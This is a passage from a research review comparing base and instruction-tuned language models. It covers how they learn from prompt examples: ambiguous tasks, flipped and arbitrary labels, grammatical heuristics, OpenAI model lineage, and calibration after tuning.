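When the instruction didn't name the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%. This average can't reveal a preference for one feature, which would show up only in the scores for each feature separately. Location and subject are each the rule equally often, so a model that always goes by location scores 50% overall by being right only when location is the rule.

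People did have one such preference, for negation, and scored 100% when it was the rule. Tamkin and colleagues suggest this may be an inductive bias that the models lack. But only 51 people took part, or eight or nine for each feature.

When the instruction did name the feature, people made almost no mistakes, and text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 were nearly as accurate. Davinci, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and the smaller tuned models did poorly. Davinci's result agrees with Si and colleagues' finding that instructions hardly helped it.

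Tamkin and colleagues also tested text-davinci-002 on a more realistic task, writing commands that create cloud storage for particular people. Both demonstrations had a Japanese name and a server region in Japan, and the next request was for someone whose name wasn't Japanese. The examples don't show whether the region should stay the same or depend on the person.

The model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes switched to another. It switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. It made almost no mistakes after one more demonstration with a name of the same origin as the test name. A user who didn't notice the ambiguity would have no reason to add that demonstration.

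### Putting the rule into words

Tamkin and colleagues asked models at the end of the 20-example prompts which rule they had adopted. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 labelled the sentences well and sometimes named the missing category when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled to name the other four.

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, studied the same ability on 24 tasks, from giving a word's first letter to translating it into German. The prompt describes someone giving a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend writing an output for each. It then lists the five input-output pairs, and the model has to complete the sentence that states the instruction.

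To score an instruction, Honovich and colleagues gave it to text-davinci-002 without demonstrations and measured how well the model did the task. Instructions written by people scored 66.4 on average. Those from the tuned model, text-davinci-002, scored 43.6, or 65.7% of the human score, and those from the base model, davinci, scored 6.5, or 9.8%.

The two models' results were much closer when Honovich and colleagues had them simply do the tasks from five demonstrations, so davinci may have worked out the tasks more often than these figures suggest. The table gives both models' accuracy at doing five of the tasks, in percent, along with the instruction text-davinci-002 wrote most often for each.

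| Task | Doing it: davinci | Doing it: text-davinci-002 | Usual instruction from text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 97 | 98 | Write the first letter of each word |
| Plural | 95 | 99 | Add "s" to the end of each word |
| Passive voice | 100 | 100 | Swap the subject and the object |
| Antonym | 84 | 83 | Reverse the input |
| Similarity of two sentences | 3 | 15 | Rate the similarity from 0 to 5 |

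Over all 24 tasks, davinci averages about 63 and text-davinci-002 about 71. These averages are rough because the tasks use different scoring methods, but the 8-point gap is much smaller than the 37-point gap in stating the task.

For all five tasks in the table, davinci's most common "instruction" was a phrase such as "The friend's output was:", which continues the story, as one would expect of a base model. Most of the difference between 65.7% and 9.8% therefore seems to come from whether the model answers the question at all, so it is weak evidence about whether the model picked up the rule.

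Even text-davinci-002's descriptions of tasks were a poor guide to how well it did them. It put sentences into the passive voice perfectly, yet 98% of the instructions it wrote for that task said only to swap the subject and object, which would turn "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". It described the sentence similarity task correctly but got 15% of the answers right.

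Honovich and colleagues found that five demonstrations usually left only one reasonable interpretation, so their study provides little information about which rules models prefer. It is useful here as a warning that a model's stated rule is weak evidence of the rule its labels follow. Researchers get better evidence by checking the model's labels on cases where the possible rules give different answers.

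### Grammar and word position

Mueller and colleagues did test such cases, and only they, among these researchers, included code-davinci-002. As the previous section described, that base model followed grammatical rules more often than text-davinci-002, which followed them more often than text-davinci-003.

Their analysis of the errors suggests that models did not always follow one of the two rules. In the question task, models that failed to move the main auxiliary verb tended to move whichever auxiliary was affirmative, rather than the first one, picking "has" over "hasn't" wherever it stood. The demonstrations didn't support this habit, since half their verbs were negative. Mueller and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining, because questions more often begin with affirmative verbs. In the tense task, most errors did follow the positional rule, with the verb agreeing with the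 nearest noun.

A second experiment tested natural language inference, with eight demonstrations from MultiNLI in the prompt and test pairs from HANS, a dataset built to detect when models use shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that sentences with the same words mean the same thing. A model using it would conclude from "The lawyer was advised by the actor" that the lawyer advised the actor. A model that relies on such shortcuts gets every pair right when the first sentence entails the second and every pair wrong when it doesn't, so the scores on the two kinds of pairs have to be read together.

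| Model | Type | True entailments (% correct) | False entailments (% correct) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 92 | 81 | 86.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 72 | 91 | 81.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 97 | 70 | 83.5 |
| PaLM | Base | 98 | 60 | 79 |
| Flan-PaLM | Tuned | 100 | 39 | 69.5 |

On the false entailments, text-davinci-002 scored 10 points higher than its base model, code-davinci-002, but it also rejected many more of the true ones. It may therefore just have become more likely to answer "no", rather than better at resisting shortcuts. Text-davinci-003 shifted towards "yes" instead. Neither tuned model was more accurate overall than the base model.

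PaLM and Flan-PaLM, two older Google models, make a cleaner comparison because Flan-PaLM is known to be PaLM with instruction tuning. Flan-PaLM accepted far more false entailments than PaLM did. On pairs such as "If the artist slept, the doctor ran" and "The artist slept", where the first sentence does not entail the second, accuracy fell from 27% for PaLM to 3% for Flan-PaLM. At least with this prompt, tuning made the model more prone to a shortcut.

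Mueller and colleagues also added written reasoning about sentence structure to each demonstration. Accuracy on the false entailments then fell to 59% for code-davinci-002, 57% for text-davinci-002 and 48% for text-davinci-003. With these prompts, text-davinci-002 no longer outperformed its base model, so the direction of the difference depended on the prompt.

### Where each OpenAI model came from

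We can attribute a difference between two models to tuning only if we know that the tuned model started from the base model it is compared with. OpenAI published an index for researchers that described how its models were trained, but later took it down. Copies survive, including an English list of the GPT-3.5 models on scuttle.klotz.me and a Chinese version on cfanz.cn that also covers the training methods. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) agrees with the index on which models were built from which, and adds that text-davinci-001 came from davinci.

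| Model | Built on | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | The original GPT-3 base model | None |
| code-davinci-002 | A newer base model, trained on text and code | None |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Supervised |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning from human comparisons |

*Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) also describes text-davinci-003 as built on text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-002 as built on code-davinci-002. It cites the index as it stood in January 2023.

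OpenAI called the supervised method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". It trained the model on responses written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7 for quality. Text-davinci-002 differs from the InstructGPT that Ouyang and colleagues described because it started from another base model and skipped the reinforcement learning step.

The second difference may be smaller than it looks. According to the copy on cfanz.cn, the highly rated outputs came from all of OpenAI's models. If some of those models had been through reinforcement learning, training on their outputs could have had some of the same effects on text-davinci-002.

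Researchers could easily mistake text-davinci-002 for the InstructGPT of the paper. Honovich and colleagues noted in May 2022 that OpenAI's interface didn't identify which models were which, and that they were assuming its models matched the paper's. A forum discussion titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* dates the index to October 2022, and one participant admits making the same mistake. Another post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, corrected an earlier claim that text-davinci-002 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

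Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't cleanly isolate reinforcement learning either. According to the index, OpenAI generally used the best data available at the time, so models trained by the same method could have had different data. This is one more reason to treat Mueller and colleagues' finding about reinforcement learning as preliminary.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues chose not to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't establish that instruction tuning was the only difference between them.

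### What survives the change of base

Tamkin et al. and Honovich et al. both concluded that a model needs to be both large and tuned, because the smaller tuned models did no better than their base versions. But according to the index, the largest tuned model, text-davinci-002, is in the GPT-3.5 series, while the smaller ones, such as text-curie-001, are not. The largest model therefore also had a newer base, so its advantage could come from its size, its base or both.

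Text-davinci-001 could help to separate these explanations, since it was made from davinci with the same type of tuning as text-davinci-002. Honovich and colleagues didn't test it, but Mueller and colleagues did. This early tuned GPT-3 failed to learn their sentence tasks, while text-davinci-002, which was built on a newer base model, learned them. The tuning data may also have improved between the two models. Without results for davinci on these tasks, we can't say how tuning changed davinci's performance.

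There is also reason to expect the newer base to help. Mueller and colleagues found that models with more code in their pretraining generally did better on the sentence tasks, and they suggest that code gives a model practice with nested structure and tracking things over long stretches. We can only guess whether that would help on AmbiBench. However, Tamkin and colleagues closed the gap on AmbiBench by fine-tuning davinci on a few hundred ambiguous examples, so further training can produce a gain of this size without a new base. Tuning could therefore have caused text-davinci-002's advantage, but this result doesn't show that it did.

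Taking code-davinci-002 as the base affects the findings differently:

- **AmbiBench and instruction induction at the largest size:** The gaps between davinci and text-davinci-002 are real, but we can't attribute them to tuning. Neither study reports results for code-davinci-002.
- **The same tests at curie's size:** These results mostly survive. Tuning hurt on AmbiBench and made almost no difference to stating the task, where curie scored 7.9 and text-curie-001 scored 8.8. Some doubt remains because, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, OpenAI hadn't released the sizes of its tuned models, and their training data may have differed too.
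- **Grammar and word position:** This result already uses the right base, and it favours the base model. It covers only two narrow tasks.
- **Si and colleagues' ambiguous demonstrations:** Their comparison was also between davinci and text-davinci-002. The large shift from source to sentiment could therefore come from tuning, from the newer base, or from both.

I would put more weight on tuning for the last of these than the index alone justifies, if only because sentiment labels are so common in tuning data.

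### Whether anyone can repeat the tests

Running AmbiBench and Si and colleagues' prompts on code-davinci-002 would remedy this, but that is no longer possible through OpenAI's ordinary service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

Code-davinci-002 appears there twice, once with that date and once with 23 March 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its models for writing code. Mueller and colleagues lost access to it partway through their project and got it back by applying to a research programme. Customers of Microsoft's cloud service could keep running existing deployments of code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 slightly longer, until 5 July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

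OpenAI's replacement base model, davinci-002, is not a substitute for davinci in repeating these experiments. Microsoft's *Davinci-002* describes it as a smaller, faster model. OpenAI scheduled davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the suggested replacement for the text-davinci models, to shut down on 28 September 2026. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but doesn't promise this for any particular model.

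The Tamkin, Honovich and Mueller teams all released their code and data, so researchers can still run the same prompts on any model whose developer has published both the base and tuned versions.

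## Same model with and without tuning: labels that contradict their meaning

Unlike davinci and text-davinci-002, PaLM and Flan-PaLM models of the same size share their pretraining, so any difference in how they respond to the same prompt comes from the tuning. The comparison doesn't show which part of the tuning causes the difference, because Flan-PaLM's tuning data combined instructions, demonstrations and conventional answers.

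In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded from PaLM models that tuning improves a model's ability to learn from demonstrations but increases its reliance on the ordinary meaning of label words even more. PaLM is long out of date, and results from other models suggest that the effect depends heavily on how a developer tunes the model.

### Flipped labels and unrelated labels

To separate the influence of the demonstrations from that of the label words, Jerry Wei and colleagues either swapped the label words, so that favourable film reviews were labelled "negative", or replaced them with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar".

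The table shows what this does to a test review that praises a film.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Answer that fits the demonstrations | Answer that fits the word's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | positive | positive |
| Flipped | negative | positive |
| Unrelated | foo | none |

The researchers used seven public datasets. Two cover sentiment, in film reviews (SST-2) and financial news. The others cover hate speech (ETHOS), subjective and objective sentences (SUBJ), duplicate questions (QQP), entailment (RTE) and types of question (TREC). Each dataset had 100 test cases, and each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, newly drawn for every test case. The prompts had no instruction and marked each text and label only with the words "Input" and "Output". For the flipped-label test, they left out TREC, which has six classes, and for PaLM they also left out RTE, whose prompts were too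 long.

They flipped only the labels in the demonstrations and kept scoring answers against the original ones, so a low score means that the model followed the flipped labels. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of a two-class task right with ordinary labels. If it then swaps every answer, its accuracy becomes

$$1 - a.$$

A model that scores 80% with ordinary labels would stay at 80% if it ignored the flipped labels and fall to 20% if it followed them perfectly. A model that was only confused by the contradiction would drift towards 50%. To score well below 50%, a model has to distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and then give the opposite label, and only the demonstrations could lead it to do that.

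An answer that is neither of the two labels also counts as wrong, so a model can lose accuracy without swapping the labels. This happened occasionally, mostly in small models.

### What tuning changed in PaLM

With unrelated labels, the tuned models did better on average, and the smallest gained the most. Flan-PaLM with 8 billion weights beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 percentage points on average and by 28 points on SST-2. Its average nearly matched that of PaLM with 62 billion weights.

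Tuning didn't always help. On SUBJ, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 23 points. Flan-PaLM also scored close to 0% on most datasets when the prompt had one demonstration per class, though not when it had two or more. Guessing between "foo" and "bar" would have scored far higher, so the tuned model was probably answering with another word.

Flipped labels had the opposite result, with the tuned model following them less than its base model did at every size and on every dataset tested. When every demonstration label was flipped, PaLM's average accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues say these averages cover six datasets, although their two exclusions leave five. Even with five, chance would move an average near 50% by only about four points, so PaLM's 31% is strong evidence that it followed the flipped labels.

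A rough sum shows how tuning could help in one test and hurt in the other. Let $d$ be how strongly the demonstrations push the model towards the label they pair with favourable reviews, and let $m$ be how strongly the ordinary meaning of "positive" pushes it towards that word. The net push towards the demonstrated label is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary labels:}\quad & d + m\\
\text{unrelated labels:}\quad & d\\
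\text{flipped labels:}\quad & d - m.
\end{aligned}
$$

The model follows flipped labels only if $d$ is larger than $m$. If tuning increases $d$ a little and $m$ a lot, the model gets better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. Real models may not add the two influences this simply, but the sum captures Jerry Wei and colleagues' explanation.

However, better learning may not explain all of the gain with unrelated labels. In this test, "foo" and "bar" still stood for a conventional distinction, such as favourable versus unfavourable. If a tuned model already tends to classify reviews by sentiment, as text-davinci-002 seemed to in Si and colleagues' experiments, it only needs to learn which label goes with which sentiment. The 9.6-point gain could therefore partly reflect a stronger bias towards familiar tasks. The drop on SUBJ would fit this explanation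 if classifying sentences as subjective or objective was less common in the tuning data, but nobody has tested this.

### A tuned model that does follow flipped labels

In the same study, OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-002 produced what looks like the opposite result to Flan-PaLM's. It averaged 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with all of them flipped. If it had swapped every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. Assuming each answer either followed the flipped labels or ignored them, text-davinci-002 followed them about five times in six.

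Flipped labels could lower the GPT-3 base models' accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, but no further. On its own, the comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002 suggests that tuning gives a model the ability to follow flipped labels, whereas the PaLM comparison suggests that tuning takes it away.

Part of this contradiction comes from davinci's weakness at the tasks. With ordinary labels, it performed only at chance on duplicate questions and entailment, and a model can't reverse a judgment it can't make. Its failure to flip its answers is therefore poor evidence that it relies strongly on label meanings.

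The rest probably has to do with text-davinci-002's base model, code-davinci-002, which Jerry Wei and colleagues count among the models large enough to learn labels from demonstrations. So the base model probably had this ability already, and OpenAI's tuning left much of it in place, though the tuning may have weakened it somewhat.

Model size also matters. Text-curie-001, a smaller tuned OpenAI model, behaved much more like Flan-PaLM. On SST-2, it followed the demonstrations 74 points less often with flipped labels than with unrelated ones, so it could learn new label words but still used familiar ones with their usual meanings.

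Even the largest Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion weights, didn't get clearly below chance, though PaLM did. The tuning data might explain this difference, but size can't. In Flan-PaLM's data, "positive" nearly always meant positive, even in the demonstrations. If the data for text-davinci-002 included prompts with unusual labels, training would have rewarded that model for reading the examples closely. OpenAI hasn't published the data, so this is only a guess.

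Tests of Meta's Llama models support the same conclusion. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran base and chat versions with up to 70 billion weights on five two-class tasks, using 16 demonstrations each time. As they flipped more of the labels, accuracy fell sharply in the large models, both base and chat, but hardly changed in the small ones. They describe the effect as similar or even stronger in the base versions. Tuning may therefore have weakened the response to flipped labels, but it didn't eliminate it. The paper reports these results only in graphs, so it's hard to say how much the base and chat versions differed.

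Shi and colleagues treat flipped labels as noise and call the small models more robust for ignoring them. Jerry Wei and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a failure to learn. Which description fits depends on whether the person who wrote the prompt flipped the labels by mistake or intended the model to follow them, and the prompt alone may not show which.

Flan-PaLM's result therefore applies most directly to one way of tuning. It gives some reason to expect other tuned models to keep using the usual meanings of labels, but text-davinci-002, which is also tuned, can follow 32 demonstrations that contradict those meanings.

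### Small open models in 2025

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran the flipped-label test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Six are tuned: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and three sizes of Gemma 3. The seventh is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the study has one matched pair. Krishna Kumar doesn't say whether the eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, is base or tuned.

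The study concludes that models of this size cannot follow flipped labels. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and dataset. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Those labels always differ, so even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score zero. The accuracy figures are more useful, and they support a less absolute conclusion.

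The table shows percent accuracy for the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the five two-class datasets, with eight demonstrations in the prompt. A lower score with flipped labels means the model followed those labels more.

| Dataset | Base: ordinary | Base: flipped | Tuned: ordinary | Tuned: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 91.9 | 37.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 92.2 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
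| QQP, duplicate questions | 77.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 71.1 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| ETHOS, hate speech | 75.2 | 34.6 | 66.8 | 53.7 |

The base model followed the flipped labels more than the instruction-tuned model did on every dataset except MRPC. SST-2 is the clearest case, because the two models did almost equally well with ordinary labels but were ten points apart with flipped ones. The gap on ETHOS is larger but harder to interpret, since the base model scored only 40.5% without any demonstrations, so something other than flipped labels can push it below 50%.

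Krishna Kumar also tested three datasets with three or four classes, rotating the labels instead of swapping them. Tuning made little difference on two of these, but on the third (news topics), the base model's accuracy was about six points lower. Over all eight datasets, accuracy with changed labels averaged 47.2% for the base model and 52.8% for the tuned one. The difference is in the same direction as in the PaLM comparison, but it is small and comes from a single pair of models.

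Even this difference is hard to attribute to label meanings, because each prompt opened with an instruction, for example to classify the sentiment of a review as POS or NEG. Flipped demonstrations contradict this instruction. Since tuned models are trained to follow instructions, the tuned Llama may have given the instruction more weight without relying any more on the meanings of the labels themselves. Jerry Wei and colleagues' prompts had no instruction, so they did not have this problem.

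The tuned models also differed a lot from one another. With flipped labels on SST-2, their accuracy ranged from 47.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 81.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. A smaller and a larger Gemma both scored between 60% and 70%, so size doesn't explain the order. This 34-point range is more than three times the gap between Llama's base and tuned versions, which suggests that accuracy depends more on which tuned model is used than on whether a model is tuned.

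Other evidence counts against the claim that small models can't learn flipped labels at all. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with little more than a billion weights scored better against flipped labels when given flipped demonstrations. Among them were Mamba models, which don't use the attention mechanism of an ordinary language model. The improvement means that the demonstrations moved the models' answers toward the flipped labels, but not necessarily that the models swapped most of their answers.

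### Whether more examples are enough

On SST-2 with flipped labels, the Llama base model's accuracy was 83.4% with two demonstrations, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, and it was still falling when Krishna Kumar's test stopped. Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations on their two-class tasks. Both versions of Llama might well have followed the flipped labels more consistently with more demonstrations.

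An earlier study suggests this improvement has a limit. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, lengthened their prompts up to the maximum the models could take. Accuracy on flipped labels rose well above chance but levelled off below accuracy on ordinary labels. The models were also much less certain of their answers with flipped labels. The models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary ones more slowly and flipped ones most slowly, as the rough sum above would predict.

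Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples in a prompt can't eliminate the effect of label relationships learned in pretraining. A conventional learning algorithm would keep improving as it received more examples that contradicted those relationships. But prompt length limited how many examples they could test, so their results don't rule out further improvement in models that accept much longer prompts.

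### Telling the model that the labels are swapped

A user can also ask for unusual labels directly. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested this with tuned models on nine two-class datasets in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*. ("Verbalizer" is their term for the rule that assigns a word to each class.) An instruction might tell the model to output "negative" if a film review is positive and "positive" if it is negative. In their main tests, the prompt had no demonstrations. The researchers scored answers against the swapped labels, so a high score here means that the model followed the instruction.

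The March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored close to 50% on average when the instruction swapped the usual label names. They were not guessing, but following the new labels on some tasks and ignoring them on others. On SST-2, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's score by five points and did not lower ChatGPT's. On SICK, an entailment dataset, it lowered their scores by 99 and 96 points, which means they gave the ordinary label almost every time.

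Li and colleagues suspect that entailment takes more reasoning, which makes the swap harder to carry out. In support of this, asking the models to think step by step helped a great deal on entailment and little on sentiment. So when a model fails to use a swapped label, the cause may be difficulty with the extra step rather than a bias toward the label's ordinary meaning.

Their comparison of model families fits the idea that the tuning data matters. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, tuned on collections of public datasets much as Flan-PaLM was, scored well below 50% on the contradictory labels, and OPT-IML did worse at 30 billion weights than at 1.3 billion. OpenAI's models and Vicuna, which was tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, improved with size. But the families also differ in their base models, and the 13-billion-weight Vicuna still did worse than guessing when the usual label names were swapped,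 even with step-by-step reasoning.

In a later test with newer versions of both models, Li and colleagues kept the instruction and added four demonstrations that followed the swapped labels. The demonstrations made a large difference to one of the models.

| Model | Swapped labels, no demonstrations | Swapped labels, four demonstrations | Ordinary labels, four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 52.1 | 56.4 | 85.1 |
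| GPT-4 | 58.4 | 88.4 | 91.7 |

GPT-4 came within about three points of its accuracy with ordinary labels, while ChatGPT barely improved. Both are tuned OpenAI models, so here too, tuning alone doesn't predict the result. GPT-4's result also shows that the limit Kossen and colleagues found doesn't apply to every model and prompt, at least when an instruction explains what the examples mean. Li and colleagues had no base version of GPT-4, so we can't tell whether tuning helped or hurt it here.

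Training on the new labels can work where prompting fails. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a task about following directions. Examples in the prompt did little for Google's Gemma 2 models, but fine-tuning the models on the same kind of examples worked better. Adding a sentence to the training prompts saying that all the answers were flipped improved the results further. This training teaches a model one particular swap, whereas symbol tuning uses arbitrary label words across many tasks to make a model rely more on the examples in its prompt in general.

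## Same model with and without tuning: personal preferences and unfamiliar patterns

Users rarely flip labels on purpose. They more often put examples in a prompt to show a model something it could not have learned in training, such as how one person writes emails or which flights one traveller likes. Like flipped labels, these examples compete with the patterns the model has already learned.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and tuned versions of three open models on many tasks of this sort: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning lowered accuracy much more often than it raised it. Two of the three tuned models were also badly overconfident, which matters mainly to people who use a model's probabilities rather than just its top answer.

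### Two uses of examples

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two things that examples can do. One is capability elicitation, where the examples call up an ability the model already has. One such task in their work is labelling IMDb film reviews by sentiment. The model can already tell praise from complaint, so the examples mainly show it what sort of answer to give.

In-context steerability is how far a model changes its output probabilities to fit new information in the prompt. One task shows the model a simulated traveller's choices among sets of three flights, with their departure times, durations, stops and prices, and the model has to predict the next choice. In the published sample prompt, the traveller makes ten choices. In eight of them, the flights differ in number of stops, and the traveller always takes one with the most stops. One of the chosen flights has two stops, lasts 14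 hours 36 minutes and costs $1,750, although a nonstop flight of 9 hours 50 minutes was available for $860.

A model that predicts people will prefer short, cheap, direct flights will be wrong about this traveller's preferences until the examples change its prediction. General knowledge about flying would not help.

Many tasks involve both uses. To predict someone's survey answers, for example, a model can use both what it learned about public opinion in training and that person's earlier answers.

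### The tasks, the measures and the prompts

The full collection, Spectrum Suite, has over 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many of them, a model has to predict one person's judgments, such as survey answers, film ratings or opinions on whether a comment is hateful. Others consist of interchangeable texts, such as haiku, or of random draws, such as tosses of a biased coin. The researchers also use part of the collection as training data for their own tuning method.

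For tasks with a fixed set of answers, accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top answer is right. The second measure, log loss, depends on how much probability the model gave to the right answer $y_k$ after a description of the task, $z$, and the earlier answers:

$$-\log p(y_k \mid z, y_0, \ldots, y_{k-1}).$$

The loss is 0 if the model was certain of the right answer, and it grows without limit as the probability of that answer approaches 0. (The formula leaves out the question that goes with each answer.)

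Sorensen and colleagues averaged both measures over different numbers of examples, from one to as many as would reasonably fit in 1,024 tokens. The maximum was 21 for the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values, but only two for a set of UK residents' opinions. A model that starts badly and learns quickly can get the same average as one that starts well and learns nothing, so the averages don't directly show how much a model learned from the examples.

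The prompt format could easily have biased the comparison, because tuned models are trained to reply in a conversation and base models to continue a document. The researchers gave the base models a plain layout with the words "Description", "Input" and "Output". They tried each tuned model with this layout and two chat layouts, and reported results for the one that worked best. This was the plain layout for Llama and a chat layout with detailed instructions for Gemma and Qwen. Those instructions explained that the examples came from a single, possibly random process and asked the model to imitate it.

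This choice favours the tuned models, so an unsuitable layout is unlikely to explain their lower accuracy. Qwen3 can reason at length before answering, but its chat prompts contained an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer immediately.

### Accuracy on new information and on familiar tasks

The table shows how often the tuned version was significantly less or more accurate than its base version. The capability datasets include IMDb reviews, science questions and MMLU exam questions.

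| Type of task | Comparisons | Lower after tuning | No significant difference | Higher after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Ordinary capability (eight datasets) | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The three outcomes in each row add up to 75, one less than the stated total of 76. The total may be a mistake, since the loss results for the steerability tasks cover 25 tasks for each of three model families, or 75 comparisons.

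If tuning had no effect, about four of 75 comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level, roughly two in each direction, so 35 drops are far too many for chance. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, a task close to what developers tune chat models for.

Sorensen and colleagues conclude that tuned models can still use examples to draw on abilities they already have, but struggle when the examples have to steer them toward new behavior. The evidence for the first claim is weaker because the tuned models may have needed the examples less, as with InstructGPT's benchmark scores. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) gives a similar reason for not comparing base and tuned models directly. A base model sees only a few examples of a task, while a tuned model may have trained on a lot of related data.

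Some evidence suggests that examples still help tuned models on familiar tasks. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), tuned models beat base models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, when the prompt contained worked solutions. Without examples, they did worse than the base models, by 32.7% for Llama 3 70B and 31.2% for Kimi K2. But the comparison is confounded because the researchers decoded the base models with a method designed to bring out step-by-step reasoning, while they sampled repeatedly from the tuned ones.

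### Why loss rises so much more than accuracy falls

The next table shows results on the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues kept out of their own training data. Each cell lists the base model's score, then the tuned model's. Accuracy is in percent, and lower loss is better.

| Task and measure | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, accuracy | 42.1 → 40.4 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 41.6 → 39.4 |
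| World Values Survey, loss | 1.50 → 4.10 | 1.74 → 4.35 | 1.57 → 1.76 |
| UK opinions, accuracy | 24.4 → 22.4 | 20.3 → 22.0 | 20.2 → 19.0 |
| UK opinions, loss | 2.50 → 10.5 | 2.62 → 9.10 | 2.58 → 2.74 |
| Flights, accuracy | 41.2 → 40.6 | 43.7 → 40.8 | 42.0 → 40.2 |
| Flights, loss | 1.32 → 4.06 | 1.29 → 2.92 | 1.45 → 1.41 |
| Chatbot preferences, accuracy | 38.0 → 44.6 | 52.0 → 46.3 | 36.0 → 39.5 |
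| Chatbot preferences, loss | 1.62 → 4.94 | 1.47 → 4.39 | 1.76 → 1.77 |
| Number game, accuracy | 64.3 → 65.6 | 69.8 → 71.0 | 62.5 → 67.5 |
| Number game, loss | 0.705 → 1.80 | 0.697 → 1.28 | 0.864 → 0.770 |

On the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell by less than two points, but its loss nearly tripled. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability Gemma gave to a person's actual answer fell from about 22% to less than 2%.

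Overconfidence can cause this without any change in the answers. Suppose a model is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions. If it always gives its chosen answer a probability of 65%, its average loss is

$$-0.65 \log 0.65 - 0.35 \log 0.35 \approx 0.65.$$

If it gives the same answers with a probability of 99%, its average loss is

$$-0.65 \log 0.99 - 0.35 \log 0.01 \approx 1.62.$$

Almost all of the increase comes from the 35% of questions that the model gets wrong. Gemma's results on the number game are similar, with accuracy close to 65% in both versions and loss rising from 0.705 to 1.80.

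The calibration results confirm that the tuned Gemma and Qwen were overconfident. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. To measure this, Sorensen and colleagues sorted the models' probabilities into ten bins and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of cases, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of cases in the bin that were right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average probability. On the World Values Survey, this error rose from 0.015 to 0.223 for Gemma and from 0.02 to 0.191 for Qwen. It also rose for both families on the other four tasks.

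Tuning affected Llama differently from Gemma and Qwen. The tuned Llama was slightly worse calibrated on the World Values Survey but better calibrated on the other four tasks. Tuning raised the loss of Gemma and Qwen on all 25 categorical tasks, but it raised Llama's on only 11, made no significant difference on another 11 and lowered it on three.

Meta may have tuned Llama in a way that preserved its calibration better, but the prompt layout could also explain the difference. The tuned Llama's reported scores come from the plain layout, while those of the tuned Gemma and Qwen come from a chat layout. A separate experiment, which used no examples and put the tuned models in a chat layout, gives the layout explanation some support. It compared the models' probabilities with a known distribution, such as the spread of opinion in a country, and the tuned Llama was further from the target than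 its base version on six of seven datasets.

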